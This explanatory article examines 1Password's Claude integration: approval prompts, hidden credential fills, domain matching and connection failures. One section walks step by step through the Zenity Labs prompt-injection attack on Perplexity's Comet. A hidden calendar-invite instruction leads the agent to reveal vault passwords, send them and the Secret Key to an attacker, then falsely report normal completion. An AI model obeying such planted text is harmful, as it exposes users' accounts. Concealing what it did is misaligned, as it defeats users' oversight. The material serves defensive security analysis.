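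The lower number of prompts probably isn't enough to make users read each one carefully. In Anthropic's study, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before much fatigue could build up. The study did not include login prompts, so its percentages don't apply directly to 1Password.

The strongest reason for requiring a fingerprint is that software can't provide one. A planted instruction might get Claude to click a button on a web page, but it can't put the user's finger on the sensor. If a request appears while the user is away from the Mac, it will wait or fail. This protection works even if the user is careless, so long as the user isn't there. (Cloud agents, which may work while the user is elsewhere, can ask for approval on a phone.)

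A fingerprint is much weaker evidence that the person has read the request. Many Mac users already use Touch ID out of habit to unlock their computers. 1Password also prompts for it when filling a person's own logins through the Mac's built-in autofill. Its November release added a setup step explaining how to turn off that prompt, which suggests some people find it tiresome. Someone who touches the sensor all day for their own logins could easily approve one of Claude's requests without reading it.

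The results also raise a question about 1Password's principle that a model should never decide who gets access. Anthropic's classifier was far better than people at recognising dangerous commands. But whether to approve a login request depends on what the user wants, which a classifier can only infer. It has no way to detect that the user meant to keep Claude out of a particular account. Classifiers also make mistakes. Even after Anthropic strengthened auto mode with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, auto mode missed 7% of a set of attacks that Apollo had designed to defeat it. It might be better to use a classifier to flag odd requests in 1Password's prompt and still leave the decision to the user.

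1Password's prompt may matter more now than it did at the launch. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that people on its Pro, Max and Team plans would soon start in auto mode by default in most of its apps. In auto mode, users see fewer requests from Claude, but they still have to approve 1Password's prompt with their fingerprint or password. The login request may therefore stand out more, and it may be the only decision a person has to make during the task.

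If a user approves a request carelessly, 1Password still keeps the password out of Claude's context and fills it only on a matching site, but the user loses control over which accounts Claude can open. People who tend to click through prompts should rely more on their choice of which 1Password account to connect, because they make it once and can take their time.

### When the apps fail to connect

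Some users never reached an approval prompt for a login. Complaints appeared on 1Password's forum from the day after the launch, describing failures at different points in the path of a request. Claude Desktop connects to the 1Password app, which connects to its own browser extension through a local relay that passes encrypted messages between them. The error gives some idea of which connection has failed.

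| What the user sees | Where the problem probably is | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| No 1Password connector in Claude | Claude's settings or version | The "Password managers" switch on a work plan; updates to Claude Desktop on a personal one |
| "Couldn't connect to 1Password" | Between Claude Desktop and the 1Password app | Whether 1Password is open, unlocked and up to date |
| "relayUnavailable" | Between the 1Password app and its browser extension | Updates to both, and the browser settings in 1Password |

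On 17 July, a user could not find 1Password in Claude's list of connectors. 1P_Blake (2026), in *Give Claude access without giving up your credentials*, replied for the company that on Team and Enterprise plans the connector appears only after an Owner turns on "Password managers". That explains the problem for many work accounts. But the next day, a second user reported that the connector was also missing from a personal Pro account, which has no such setting. An old version of Claude Desktop or a gradual release could explain this, but the exchange doesn't confirm either.

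**"relayUnavailable".** *Agentic Autofill for Claude always fails with "relayUnavailable"* (Sa371, 2026) describes a user who approved the pairing with Touch ID but then saw every login request fail, in both Cowork and Claude Code. The user had the required versions and had already restarted Chrome, 1Password and the Mac, paired the apps again, and switched from a test version of the extension to the stable one. 1Password's support chatbot suggested commands for an unrelated developer tool. Since pairing had succeeded, the fault was probably in the relay, as the error's name implies.

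A second user in the thread had a similar failure with a different label, "decode", which suggests that the receiving program couldn't read a message it was sent. The user's post included an explanation, apparently written by Claude, that its instructions didn't cover this error. Claude could therefore report the failure but had no advice on fixing it.

On 21 July, a 1Password employee asked for diagnostic reports, and the next day confirmed that the support team had received one from Sa371. No solution followed in the thread. On 16 October, another user asked for an update and described a slightly different problem, in which Claude's settings showed 1Password as connected but no chat could use it.

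A user who reported the error **"Couldn't connect to 1Password"** on 23 July saw it immediately after selecting Connect. 1P_Blake asked whether all four pieces of software were installed and which versions they were. The user had all four, and the 1Password app and extension both met the stated minimum versions. On 31 August, an Enterprise customer posted a nearly identical report with a newer version, 8.12.34. Both administrator switches were on, the 1Password app was unlocked, and restarting everything had made no difference.

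It isn't clear whether 1Password has fixed either of these connection errors. Its Mac release notes up to 1 December list no such fix, and neither does Releasebot's *1Password Browser Updates & Release Notes*, which covers the extension. Some of the listed fixes are for similar but separate problems. In September, 1Password fixed a fault that kept its Safari extension from connecting to the app, but Sa371 was using Chrome. The December release fixed an authorisation prompt that could get stuck if someone submitted it without a password, but not a prompt that never appears. The company may have corrected the original faults without listing them. The few forum posts also don't show how common the failures were, since people whose setup works seldom write about it.

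Anyone who gets one of these errors now should first update all four programs. If the extension won't connect to the app, 1Password recommends checking the browser and the settings in both programs. In the desktop app, the setting is "Integrate with browser extension", under Browser. If that doesn't work, sending a diagnostic report to 1Password's support team is more useful than repeated pairing, which made no difference for Sa371.

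In all the reported cases, the sign-in stopped before 1Password released a login, so the failures were annoying but did not expose a password. The risk is that a frustrated user will then paste the password into the chat. Signing in to the website by hand in Chrome before starting the task is a much safer workaround.

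## Filling the login out of Claude's sight

After the user approves a request, 1Password still has to put the password into a web page that Claude can normally read. It uses its own software to carry the login to the page, and Claude stops reading the page in the meantime. For the Amazon order in the previous section, the sequence in 1Password's security documentation would go like this:

1. The 1Password desktop app decrypts the approved login.
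2. The app encrypts the login again and sends it to the 1Password browser extension through a relay on the same Mac.
3. The extension keeps the login in memory in encrypted form and never writes it to disk.
4. Claude in Chrome stops reading and tracking the page.
5. The extension fills in the form, provided the page matches a website saved with the login, and submits it.
6. 1Password checks that the form was really sent.
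7. If it was, 1Password reports success and Claude looks at the page again. If not, 1Password empties every field it filled before it reports the failure.

The password doesn't pass through 1Password's or Anthropic's servers on its way to the page. Claude can trigger the fill, but only 1Password's software decrypts the login.

| Stage | Who can read the password | What Claude receives |
|---|---|---|
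| In the vault | No one until the user unlocks 1Password | Nothing |
| After approval | The 1Password desktop app | The item's title, username or email address, and saved websites |
| Crossing the relay | No one between the app and the extension | Nothing more |
| Waiting in the extension | The extension, when it decrypts the login | Nothing more |
| Filling and submitting | The extension, the web page and any script running on it | Nothing, because it isn't reading the page |
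| After a successful submission | The website | Notice that the fill succeeded |
| After a failed submission | Any script that read the fields before 1Password cleared them | Notice that the fill failed |

Clearing the fields hides the password from Claude, but it can't take the password back from a script that has already copied it.

### The encrypted link between the app and the extension

Browsers keep extensions separate from the rest of the computer, so the 1Password app can't pass a login directly to its own extension. The relay carries messages between them over a loopback connection, which a computer uses to connect to itself, so the traffic never leaves the Mac. Other programs on the Mac may be able to reach the same connection, so the app and the extension each need to confirm the other's identity.

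They do this with a protocol based on Noise, a public framework for building encrypted connections, which WhatsApp also uses. A Noise connection begins with a handshake, in which two programs agree on a secret key without ever sending it. In simplified form, the app picks a random private number *a* and sends the public value *g^a*, where *g* is a number that everyone knows. The extension picks *b* and sends *g^b*. Each program then raises the value it received to the power of its own private number, and both arrive at *g^(ab)*. The arithmetic uses a number system in which computing *a* from *g^a* is impractical, so a program that intercepts both public values can't compute the key.

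If the app and the extension don't check each other's identity during the exchange, a malicious program between them could agree on a separate key with each and read every message it passed along. Mutual authentication prevents this. Each side has a longer-lived key that the other can recognise, and the handshake mixes those keys into the result. An impostor without the right private key gets a different result and can't decrypt anything.

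1Password doesn't explain how the app and the extension first learn each other's keys. It does say that on a Mac, the app checks the extension's ID and the browser's code signature before accepting the ordinary connection between the two.

With this encryption, the relay can't read or change the messages it carries. It can still fail to deliver one, which is probably what happened to the users who saw "relayUnavailable".

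Once the login arrives, the extension protects it with AES-256-GCM, a standard encryption method. Its 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to guess. GCM also adds a short check value to the encrypted data, which lets the extension detect and reject any data that has been changed. The encryption keys come from the secrets of one agent session, so another session can't use the login. Encryption gives less protection against malicious software that can read the extension's memory, because the extension must be able to decrypt the login to fill it.

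### While Claude stops reading the page

During the sign-in, the web page holds the readable password only during the fill. The dots in a password field hide the text from people and screenshots, but an extension with permission to read the page can usually get it. Fields for one-time codes often show the digits. Claude in Chrome can read pages and take screenshots, so without the pause it could see both the password and the code.

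1Password writes that "the agent sleeps" during the fill, but does not describe anything that would force Claude in Chrome to stop reading. The pause seems to depend on Anthropic's extension working correctly. If so, a bug in that extension could expose a password even if 1Password's software worked perfectly. No such bug is known, but the possibility is worth testing.

The pause has an advantage over telling the model not to look. If Anthropic's software stops collecting the page, the model has nothing to read, and a planted instruction can't change that. The user can also watch the form, which should fill and disappear within moments on an ordinary sign-in. If Claude starts working again while dots or a code are still in the form, the user should stop the task and clear the fields.

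### What Claude learns about the login

Claude can list the items the user has approved, with the title, username or email address, and websites saved on each. 1Password likens this list to the suggestions its extension normally shows beside a login form. Claude needs some of this information to choose correctly between, say, a household account and a business account. Because Claude sees a summary of each item without the secrets, Cohen and Culea go slightly too far when they write that it "never sees the vault item".

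The summary enters Claude's context, so a planted instruction could trick Claude into revealing it. An email address and a shop's name would help someone write a convincing phishing message. Some banks use a customer number as the username, and a user may not want that number in a saved chat.

Item titles are worth checking because people sometimes put notes in them. A title such as "Joint account, PIN 4821" would give Claude the PIN as soon as the user approved the login. A saved website address that contains a private access link would reveal that link in the same way. Moving such details to the item's notes would keep them out of the summary.

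### How 1Password matches a login to a website

1Password fills a login only on a page that matches a website saved with that login. Suppose a planted message sends Claude to a copy of Amazon's sign-in page at amazon.com.order-check.example. A hurried person might notice only the beginning of that address. 1Password checks the registered domain, order-check.example, and won't fill the password because it doesn't match amazon.com.

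1Password finds the registered part using the Public Suffix List, a public catalogue of the endings, such as "com" and "co.uk", under which people can register names. It takes the ending and adds the label before it, so www.amazon.co.uk becomes amazon.co.uk. Without the list, software might treat "co.uk" as the site's name and offer an Amazon password to every site whose address ends in "co.uk".

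The default setting is fairly broad. According to 1Password's guide to autofill behaviour, a login saved for appleid.apple.com also matches apple.com, developer.apple.com and even icloud.com, because 1Password adds its own rules for sites that belong to the same organisation. This keeps a login working when a company moves its sign-in page to another part of its site.

Agentic fills use the same software as 1Password's normal autofill, which has some further protections. 1Password won't fill a login in an embedded frame (a page displayed inside another page) if the login's saved address doesn't match the frame's origin. Otherwise, an attacker's frame inside a legitimate page could collect the password. The software also tries to avoid filling hidden fields. These checks sometimes stop a legitimate login, particularly when a site embeds a sign-in form run by another company.

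Website matching is one of the best reasons to use the integration. It protects the password even if Claude and the user both believe a fake page is real. A password pasted into the chat lacks this protection, because Claude could type it anywhere.

### Where matching doesn't help

Matching confirms a page's address but can't detect that an attacker has taken over the real site. If a malicious script is running on Amazon's own sign-in page, 1Password will fill the form and the script can read the password. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts and notes that the risk applies equally when a person signs in. Submitting the form immediately shortens the time the password is on the page, but a script needs only a moment to read it.

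A stolen one-time code is less useful than a stolen password. 1Password explained in an August 2025 advisory that an attacker who captures a code can't generate new ones from it. But an attacker who captured both the password and the code could use them immediately.

The broad default setting creates another gap. A university might let departments and students run their own pages under its main address. If an attacker took over one of those pages and added a fake sign-in form, a login saved for the university's email could match it. 1Password acknowledges that a malicious subdomain could expose a login.

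Users can close this gap by changing an item's setting to "Only fill on this exact host". In the 1Password app, they open the item, select Edit, and choose the setting from the button beside the website field. 1Password then treats www.apple.com and apple.com as different sites, so a login that uses both needs both addresses. Changing every login would be tedious, but it's worth doing for an email or work account with a stable sign-in address.

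1Password has had to narrow a similar rule in its own software. Its browser extension can sign a user in to 1Password.com automatically, and it used to accept requests to do so from any page on a domain that 1Password controlled, including some pages on outside marketing platforms. Guy Fischman, a security researcher, reported that an attacker who broke into one of them might have obtained sign-in details. 1Password found no sign that this had happened, and limited the feature to the pages that needed it. The fix came in version 8.12.21 of the extension, so anyone with the minimum version for the Claude integration already has it.

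Matching doesn't protect a login if the item contains a wrong address. As the previous section explained, a user might add a fake address because 1Password didn't suggest a login. 1Password also saves the current website with a new login, so someone who first typed the password on a fake page and accepted the offer to save it would have stored the attacker's address. An old address can become unsafe too, for example if a small shop closes and someone else registers its domain name. Before using an important login with Claude, it's worth opening the item and removing any unfamiliar address.

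### The short claims and the detailed documentation

Any password used to sign in has to leave 1Password, because it must appear in the page and reach the website. 1Password's own documentation acknowledges that once the form is submitted, the values are "in the hands of the destination site". Cohen and Culea's statement in the launch post that "your credentials never leave 1Password" therefore can't be literally true. It would be more accurate to say that 1Password never gives the password to Claude.

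The launch post also says that access ends when the task is complete. It normally does, but this depends on Claude signalling that it has finished. If Claude stalls and never sends the signal, the login stays in the extension until someone closes the browser or the nine-hour limit runs out.

The login remains available to the same agent session for nine hours, even if the user needed it for only five minutes. It stays encrypted and hidden from Claude, and 1Password would fill it only on a matching page, but a misled agent might be able to sign in to the approved site again after the user had signed out.

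A user who suspects that a task has stalled should quit Chrome. On a Mac, closing the last window normally leaves the browser running, so the user should choose Quit from the Chrome menu. Quitting removes the login from the extension, but it may not sign the user out of the website.

The nine-hour limit comes from the documentation for Claude, and other agents may work differently. 1Password writes in its FAQ for 1Password for Agents, the wider product announced in October, that it removes the credential once the website accepts the login. It isn't clear whether 1Password removes the credential only from the page or also from the extension's memory. 1Password also warns in the FAQ that the frequency of approval requests may vary by integration.

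Cohen and Culea write that after filling in a login, 1Password checks that no secrets were exposed on the page, and Anthropic repeats this in its guide. The more detailed security documentation describes checking that the form was submitted and clearing it after a failure, but gives no details of a separate search for exposed secrets.

### A compromised Mac or Claude app

1Password doesn't claim that these protections work on a Mac that an attacker already controls. Such an attacker might read the password from the browser during the fill, or steal the cookie that keeps the user signed in afterward. Encrypting the relay doesn't help if the attacker controls a program at one end of it.

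1Password's *DEF CON 2024 Disclosure* describes an attack of this general kind, reported by Robinhood's red team, the staff who test the trading company's defences by attacking them. Malicious software already running on the victim's computer could impersonate part of the browser in its connection to the 1Password app and get past 1Password's checks. The attack shows why a valid browser signature can't prove that everything on the connection is trustworthy. The report predates the Claude integration and doesn't show that the new encrypted relay has the same flaw.

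A compromised copy of Claude Desktop is a narrower problem, because the user would still have to approve each false request. The prompt would correctly name Claude as the source, so the user would have to notice that the request itself made no sense.

1Password's list of accepted risks doesn't separately cover a compromised Claude *extension*, which might be more serious during a fill. If the extension ignored the pause, it could wait for the user to approve an ordinary Amazon request and then read the password from the page. That follows from how browser extensions generally work, and no one has reported it happening here. Keeping Chrome and Anthropic's extension up to date is therefore as important as updating 1Password.

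If the Mac itself may be infected, the user should disconnect it and change important passwords from another device, because changing them on the Mac could give the attacker the new ones.

### Sign-ins that take more than one step

Many websites put the username and password on separate pages. 1Password's documentation describes filling and submitting a single form and doesn't explain what happens when there are two. The setup guide uses Amazon as its example, and Amazon commonly splits its sign-in this way, so the company presumably expects it to work. 1Password probably fills the username, Claude looks at the page again, and 1Password then fills the password during a second pause. Claude would learn nothing new between the pages because it already has the username.

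A one-time code requested after the password is similar. 1Password supports these codes, and the Stripe example in the launch post includes one. The code belongs to the same item as the password, so one approval should be enough for both, but 1Password doesn't specify whether requesting the code later can trigger another prompt. A second prompt for the same Amazon login shortly after the first isn't suspicious in itself, though a prompt for a different login would be.

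The integration can fill only the codes that 1Password generates. If a website sends its code by text message or email, the user should enter it by hand. Letting Claude fetch it from the user's mailbox would put the code into Claude's context, along with any other messages Claude read while looking for it.

Websites often ask for the password again before changing an email address or adding a payee, to make sure the account's owner is present. If the extension still has the approved login, Claude might be able to pass this check with another fill. 1Password writes that the next request starts with another prompt, which suggests the user would have to approve it. But it also describes approval as releasing an item until the session ends, which suggests a repeated fill might not need approval. Until 1Password clarifies this, users shouldn't count on a website's second password check to stop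 Claude.

Unusual forms can also make a fill fail. 1Password says automatic submission doesn't always work properly because websites build their forms differently. With normal autofill, a user can turn off automatic submission for a troublesome site and press the sign-in button themselves. An agentic fill has to submit the form before Claude looks again, and 1Password doesn't explain how that setting affects it. If a fill fails twice on the same site, signing in by hand is the simplest solution.

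### Sites that display the password back

The design assumes that a successful submission removes the password from the page. But a badly built website might include the password in an error message, or leave it in the form after rejecting it. Some old forms put everything the user enters into the address of the next page, where Claude could read it from the browser tab.

A website can reject a login even after the form is sent successfully. If the saved password is out of date, 1Password might correctly detect that the form was sent, but the site would show the login form again. The documentation doesn't cover this case.

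The check for exposed secrets may catch some of these problems. ITPro describes it as "continuous field analysis", in which 1Password scans the page after every autofill. The name suggests that it checks form fields, but 1Password hasn't explained whether it also searches error messages and web addresses, or what it does when it finds a secret there. The check also can't be expected to protect a password that the website displays much later, such as on an account settings page.

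Large, well-maintained sites are unlikely to display passwords this way. The risk is greater with old club websites, small internal tools and the settings pages of home routers. For these, the user can sign in by hand first and check whether the password appears afterwards, either on the page or in the address bar. If a password appears while Claude is reading the page, the user should assume it has entered Claude's context and change it on the website. Deleting the chat isn't enough, because other copies may exist.

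### Passkeys and "Sign in with Google"

At launch, 1Password's setup guide said passkeys weren't supported and warned that "Sign in with Google" and similar buttons could cause problems. Passkeys and these buttons are hard to support for different reasons.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys, not text that software can put into a form. The user's device or password manager stores the private key, and the website stores the matching public key. At sign-in, the website sends a random challenge, the device or password manager signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature without ever receiving the private key.

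This would suit agents well because the page would never contain a secret that an attacker could reuse. According to 1Password's advisory on browser attacks, someone who compromised the right website could steal at most one signature, which can't be used again. Passkey support would therefore remove the most exposed moment in the current design. Until it arrives, 1Password can fill the password for accounts that accept both methods, but users have to sign in by hand to accounts that accept only a passkey.

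With "Sign in with Google," the website sends the browser to Google, which identifies the user and sends the browser back with proof of who they are. If Google asks for a password, 1Password needs the login for the Google account. Approving that login could leave the browser signed in to Gmail and Google Drive when the task only required a recipe site. If the user is already signed in to Google, Claude may be able to continue without a password, and so without a prompt from 1Password.

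That access is broad, which is a good reason to be careful with these buttons even where they work. For a minor site that Claude will visit often, creating an ordinary password is safer than giving Claude a way into the user's main Google account.

### Audits and reported flaws

Most of the evidence for this design comes from the companies that built it. 1Password's public list of security audits includes no report on 1Password for Claude. The list includes a 2020 code review and penetration test by Independent Security Evaluators, six years before the integration. Since November 2025, 1Password has distributed its annual penetration tests through a separate Trust Center, and it may hold back reports on unreleased features, so an outside firm could have tested the integration without appearing on the public list.

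1Password also has certifications for its general security practices and pays researchers who report flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. Fischman's report on the 1Password.com sign-in came through HackerOne. These are good reasons to think 1Password takes reports seriously, but they don't establish whether Claude in Chrome reliably stops reading at the right moment.

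The best-known recent flaw in password managers' autofill is clickjacking, in which a web page disguises or covers part of the screen so that a person clicks something without realising it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, warned in *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025) that malicious pages could manipulate the menus that several password managers add to websites. In an advisory two months earlier, 1Password confirmed that an attacker could trick a person into filling a login. The attacker couldn't read the login without also compromising the website it belonged to.

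1Password concluded that clickjacking had no complete technical fix, and added optional confirmation prompts. The attack doesn't directly apply to a login that Claude requests, because the extension hides its menus from the page and the user approves in the desktop app. A compromised website poses the same danger in both cases.

The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* concluded at launch that the integration's resistance to prompt injection "remains to be seen". It noted that researchers had recently tricked AI browsers into leaking credentials, and that Claude's extension was among those affected. It also reported that Joe Supan, CNET's specialist on password managers, would normally be very wary of giving an agent access to one but thought the safeguards looked good. Neither The Next Web nor Supan described testing the fill.

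A convincing test would use fake accounts with distinctive passwords on a range of difficult websites, including some that split the login across two pages and some that repeat the password in an error message. The testers would search everything the model received for those passwords. They would also need to interrupt the fill at different points, for example by closing a tab or cutting the connection to the website.

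Users can try a small version of this themselves by creating an account on an unimportant site with a unique password, saving it in 1Password, and asking Claude to sign in. They can then search the saved session for the password, without typing it into the chat. Finding it would be clear evidence of a leak, while its absence would be mildly reassuring, since the history a user can see may not include everything Claude read.

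## Keeping the agent out of the rest of the vault

While the 1Password extension is unlocked, anyone at the keyboard can search the vault, reveal a password and copy it. An agent that clicks and types in the same browser could do much the same, and a planted instruction could make it try. The approval prompt and the hidden fill don't prevent this, because the agent could look up a password without requesting a login.

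1Password built its account security mainly to keep out strangers on other devices. To sign in on a new device, a person needs both the account password and the Secret Key, a long code that the user's device generates and 1Password can't recover. An agent in the user's browser needs neither, because the user has already signed in with both.

### The attack on Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. In September 2025 Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password, which prompted a test by Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security software for agents. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how the researchers got Comet to steal a password from an unlocked vault, and then to take over the whole 1Password account. The researchers reported the attacks to Perplexity and 1Password on 3 November 2025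 and published them on 3 March 2026.

The attack needed three conditions:

- The user had the 1Password extension in Comet, and it was unlocked. In Zenity's tests it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default.
- The extension was set to sign the user in to 1Password.com automatically, which was also the default. People can view their vaults and change their account settings on that website.
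- The user asked Comet to deal with something an attacker had written. Zenity used a calendar invitation, but an email, a document or a web page would also have worked.

The theft then went through these stages:

1. The attacker sent an invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and instructions much further down, where few people would look.
2. The user asked Comet to handle the invitation. Comet read all of it and treated the instructions as part of the task.
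3. Comet went to 1Password.com, and the unlocked extension signed it in.
4. Comet searched for a login, opened it and revealed the password.
5. Comet opened a web address on the attacker's server, with the username and password written into the address. The server recorded them.
6. Comet returned to the calendar and reported that it had finished.

All this could happen in the background, in Comet's side panel, while the user looked at the calendar. Website matching didn't help because Comet had read the password on 1Password's own site and then visited another page, so 1Password had no fill request to refuse.

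In the second version of the attack, Comet opened the account settings, used the extension to fill in the current account password, and changed it to one the attacker had chosen. 1Password then offered a new Emergency Kit, a document that contains the Secret Key, and Comet sent the key and the account's email address to the attacker. With these and the new password, the attacker could sign in from another device, unless the account also required a second proof of identity.

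Two-factor authentication on the 1Password account would therefore have kept the attacker out at the final step. In a company that uses single sign-on, Comet could not have changed the password without an administrator's approval. But neither measure would have prevented the first version of the attack, in which Comet read passwords from a vault that was already open.

Zenity Labs calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything malicious, though they do have to ask Comet to handle the invitation. Zenity showed that the attack worked on its own test account but doesn't report how often it succeeded, so its reliability is unclear. Zenity also tested only one browser, and other agents may be harder or easier to mislead.

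### Who was at fault, and what the companies changed

1Password decided within three weeks that the attack didn't reveal a vulnerability in its product. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, called it an "ecosystem-level risk" that arises when an agent with the user's permissions reads untrusted material, and pointed out that the attack didn't break 1Password's encryption or bypass its controls. Perplexity accepted that Comet had a vulnerability. Zenity Labs (2026) also placed the root cause in Comet in its press release, but Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury described the problem as "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems" rather than a bug.

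Comet made the mistake, and 1Password's extension did what a signed-in user would have expected, but 1Password's default settings made the mistake far more harmful. Without automatic sign-in, Comet would have reached a sign-in page instead of an open vault.

Hall and Sen also noted that the extension gives access to one item at a time and has no command to export the whole vault. That would slow a thief down, but an agent can open one item after another, and someone who has taken over the account has time to read everything.

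By mid-February 2026, users of Comet and 1Password had five defences that Zenity credited to the two companies:

| Company | Defence | Did users have to turn it on? | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Better detection of planted instructions | No | Made this particular attack harder |
| Perplexity | Stricter rules on asking the user before sensitive actions | No | Given the user a chance to stop Comet |
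| Perplexity | A list of sites where the agent can't work | Yes | Kept Comet off 1Password.com, if the user had listed it |
| 1Password | A setting to stop automatic sign-in to 1Password.com | Yes | Left Comet at the sign-in page |
| 1Password | A prompt before the extension fills a login | Yes | Asked the user before filling the account password |

Zenity Labs considered the list of blocked sites the strongest of Perplexity's three changes, because it works however an attacker words the instructions. But it criticized the decision to leave the most dependable protections off by default. The criticism is fair, because someone who has never heard of the attack has no reason to look for the settings that prevent it.

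The last defence in the table is a prompt before filling logins, which 1Password already offered in August 2025, three months before Zenity's report.

1Password at first defended automatic sign-in. In February 2026, a customer posting as dragon1 complained on the company's forum that an unlocked extension gave direct access to an account's management pages. An employee replied that this was "an intended feature, not a security vulnerability", because the user had already unlocked the extension.

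Five months later, the company switched the feature off for everyone. In *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing*, hegguardo (2026) asked where it had gone, and a 1Password employee confirmed on 28 July that the company had disabled it temporarily. 1Password's support team had told the same customer that it was adding safeguards and hoped to restore the feature, but gave no date. Releasebot's copy of the extension's release notes doesn't mention the feature's return in any entry up to 1 December. 1Password didn't say whether agents were the reason, and Guy Fischman's report about the same feature, described in the previous section, would also have been a good reason to disable it.

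### How Agentic Mode works

Agentic Mode, which 1Password released with the Claude integration in July 2026, takes the extension away from the agent while the agent is using the browser. It works in four steps:

1. Claude, or another agent that 1Password supports, takes control of a browser tab. Agentic Mode starts automatically.
2. The extension removes its interface from the page. The suggestions under login fields disappear, along with offers to save passwords and other notifications.
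3. If Claude needs a login, it has to go through the usual approval prompt. It can't reach anything the user hasn't approved.
4. When the agent session ends or the tab closes, Agentic Mode ends and the extension works normally again.

Agentic Mode is part of the 1Password extension, so it doesn't depend on the Claude integration. If someone has 1Password in Chrome but has never connected it to Claude, the extension still hides itself when Claude starts a task such as comparing washing machine prices. Claude can't request a login without the integration, so it shouldn't be able to get anything from the extension.

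The user can also use the missing suggestions to check whether Agentic Mode is running. If 1Password's icon still appears in the username field of a login page in the agent's tab, Agentic Mode probably isn't running, and the user should stop the task and lock the extension.

### Which tabs it affects, and how to cancel it

1Password's two help articles differ on how much of the browser Agentic Mode affects. According to the security article, it applies to the tab the agent controls, but the setup guide warns that the user can't interact with the extension or use it to sign in to other websites while the mode is on.

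Both could be true if they describe different parts of the extension. 1Password could remove its suggestions from web pages in one tab and leave them in another. The window that opens from the 1Password toolbar icon serves the whole browser, so locking it would affect every tab. But the setup guide seems to describe a broader restriction, because it tells people who want to fill logins elsewhere to close Claude's tabs first. Until 1Password clarifies this, users should expect to lose the extension throughout Chrome while Claude is working. They can probably still fill other logins by using 1Password in a second browser.

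Anthropic's and 1Password's instructions for cancelling seem to conflict. Anthropic tells users to open the 1Password extension to confirm that Agentic Mode is active or to cancel the task, and SiliconANGLE reported that users could switch the mode off at any time. But 1Password says in its setup guide that the extension is unavailable and that users have to close the Claude tab group, the set of tabs Chrome groups together for Claude's work.

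Closing the tab group is the better way to end Agentic Mode. The method comes from the company that makes the mode, and it fits the security article, in which closing the tab also ends it. The extension may still show a status message with a cancel button, which would explain the other two descriptions, but a user in a hurry shouldn't have to look for it.

If the extension had a cancel button, Claude in Chrome shouldn't be able to press it, because 1Password's toolbar window runs outside web pages, where scripts on a page can't reach it. An agent that controls the whole computer's mouse and keyboard might be able to click the button as a person would. For that kind of agent, locking 1Password is safer than relying on a hidden menu.

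### Would Agentic Mode have stopped the Comet attack?

Agentic Mode would probably have stopped Zenity's attack as the researchers carried it out, provided that 1Password recognised Comet as an agent. The attack first used the extension to sign in to 1Password.com automatically. 1Password now blocks this during an Agentic Mode session, as *1Password in the browser 8.12.32* announced on 11 August (1P_SimonH, 2026). Comet then got the extension to fill the account password while changing the account settings. Agentic Mode hides the extension's interface, so an agent would have to request that login, and the user would see a prompt.

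It isn't clear whether the block on automatic sign-in existed when Agentic Mode came out in July. The August release notes list it as new, but they also list 1Password for Claude as new, almost four weeks after its launch. If the block came later, Agentic Mode ran without it for up to two weeks before 1Password switched off automatic sign-in for everyone.

The same update stops people from pasting their Secret Key into a website. This helps against fake sign-in pages, but it wouldn't have prevented Comet's theft of the key, because Comet put the stolen details into a web address instead of pasting them into a form.

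The biggest remaining gap is a vault that the user has opened at 1Password.com. Agentic Mode hides the extension, but 1Password.com is a web page, and 1Password doesn't describe anything that would stop an agent from reading it. If someone unlocks the site to update a shared login and then gives Claude a task in the same browser, a planted instruction might send Claude there to open items and reveal passwords. Claude's own safeguards might prevent that, but only if Claude or Anthropic's software detects that something is wrong.

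Cohen and Culea's promise that "the rest of the vault stays out of reach" is therefore too broad. It is reasonable for the extension, but users can't count on it for the website. With automatic sign-in disabled, people have to unlock 1Password.com themselves, so they at least know when it has been unlocked. It is safer to lock the site and close its tab before starting Claude. The desktop app is better for looking something up while Claude is working, since a browser agent can't read it.

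A second way around Agentic Mode is for Claude to request the login to 1Password itself, since many people keep their account password in their own vault. The user should refuse this request, because hardly any task could justify it.

**Agents that 1Password doesn't recognise.** Cohen and Culea wrote that the extension locks down when a "compatible" agent takes over. They said it supports agents other than Claude but didn't name them, and 1Password hasn't explained how the extension detects an agent. If the extension fails to detect one, it will treat the agent's clicks as the user's. Its menus will stay on the page, and the agent can use them to fill logins without a prompt from the desktop app.

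Neither 1Password's help articles nor its release notes list Comet as a compatible agent, so Comet users shouldn't assume that Agentic Mode protects them. They can add 1Password.com to the blocked sites in the assistant section of Comet's settings. For a new or unfamiliar agent, the most reliable solution is a separate browser profile without the 1Password extension, because the agent then has no password manager to operate.

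### Disguised menus

Hiding the extension's menus also removes the target of clickjacking, the older attack mentioned in the previous section. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that the security researcher Marek Tóth had tested 11 password manager extensions, including 1Password and iCloud Passwords, and found all of them vulnerable.

Password managers add their suggestions to the web page itself. 1Password puts its menu in a protected frame, so the page can't read what is inside. But the page can still control how the frame looks, and a malicious page can make it completely transparent. The attacker then places something ordinary, such as the button that closes a cookie notice, in the same spot. A visitor who tries to close the notice clicks 1Password's suggestion instead. The extension fills in an invisible form, and the page can send the contents to the attacker.

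What an attacker could get from 1Password this way depended on the type of item:

- Names, addresses and other personal details were the most exposed, because 1Password could fill them on any website.
- Logins and one-time codes were safer, because of website matching.
- Credit cards were safe from a silent theft. 1Password already showed an alert that belonged to the browser, which a web page can't hide.

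Each click could release only one item. 1Password said it had received no reports of criminals using the attack. According to The Hacker News, 1Password and LastPass classed Tóth's reports as "informative", a label for findings that a company doesn't plan to treat as flaws. 1Password then extended its optional prompts to personal details in version 8.11.7.2, which it submitted to the browser stores on 20 August 2025.

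CERT/CC suggested that worried users consider turning autofill off or limiting it. 1Password argued that this would do more harm than good, because people without autofill tend to reuse weak passwords and paste them into fake sites. 1Password's advice is better for most people, since fake sign-in pages are a much more common danger than invisible menus. The prompts are a reasonable compromise, because users keep autofill but have to confirm each fill.

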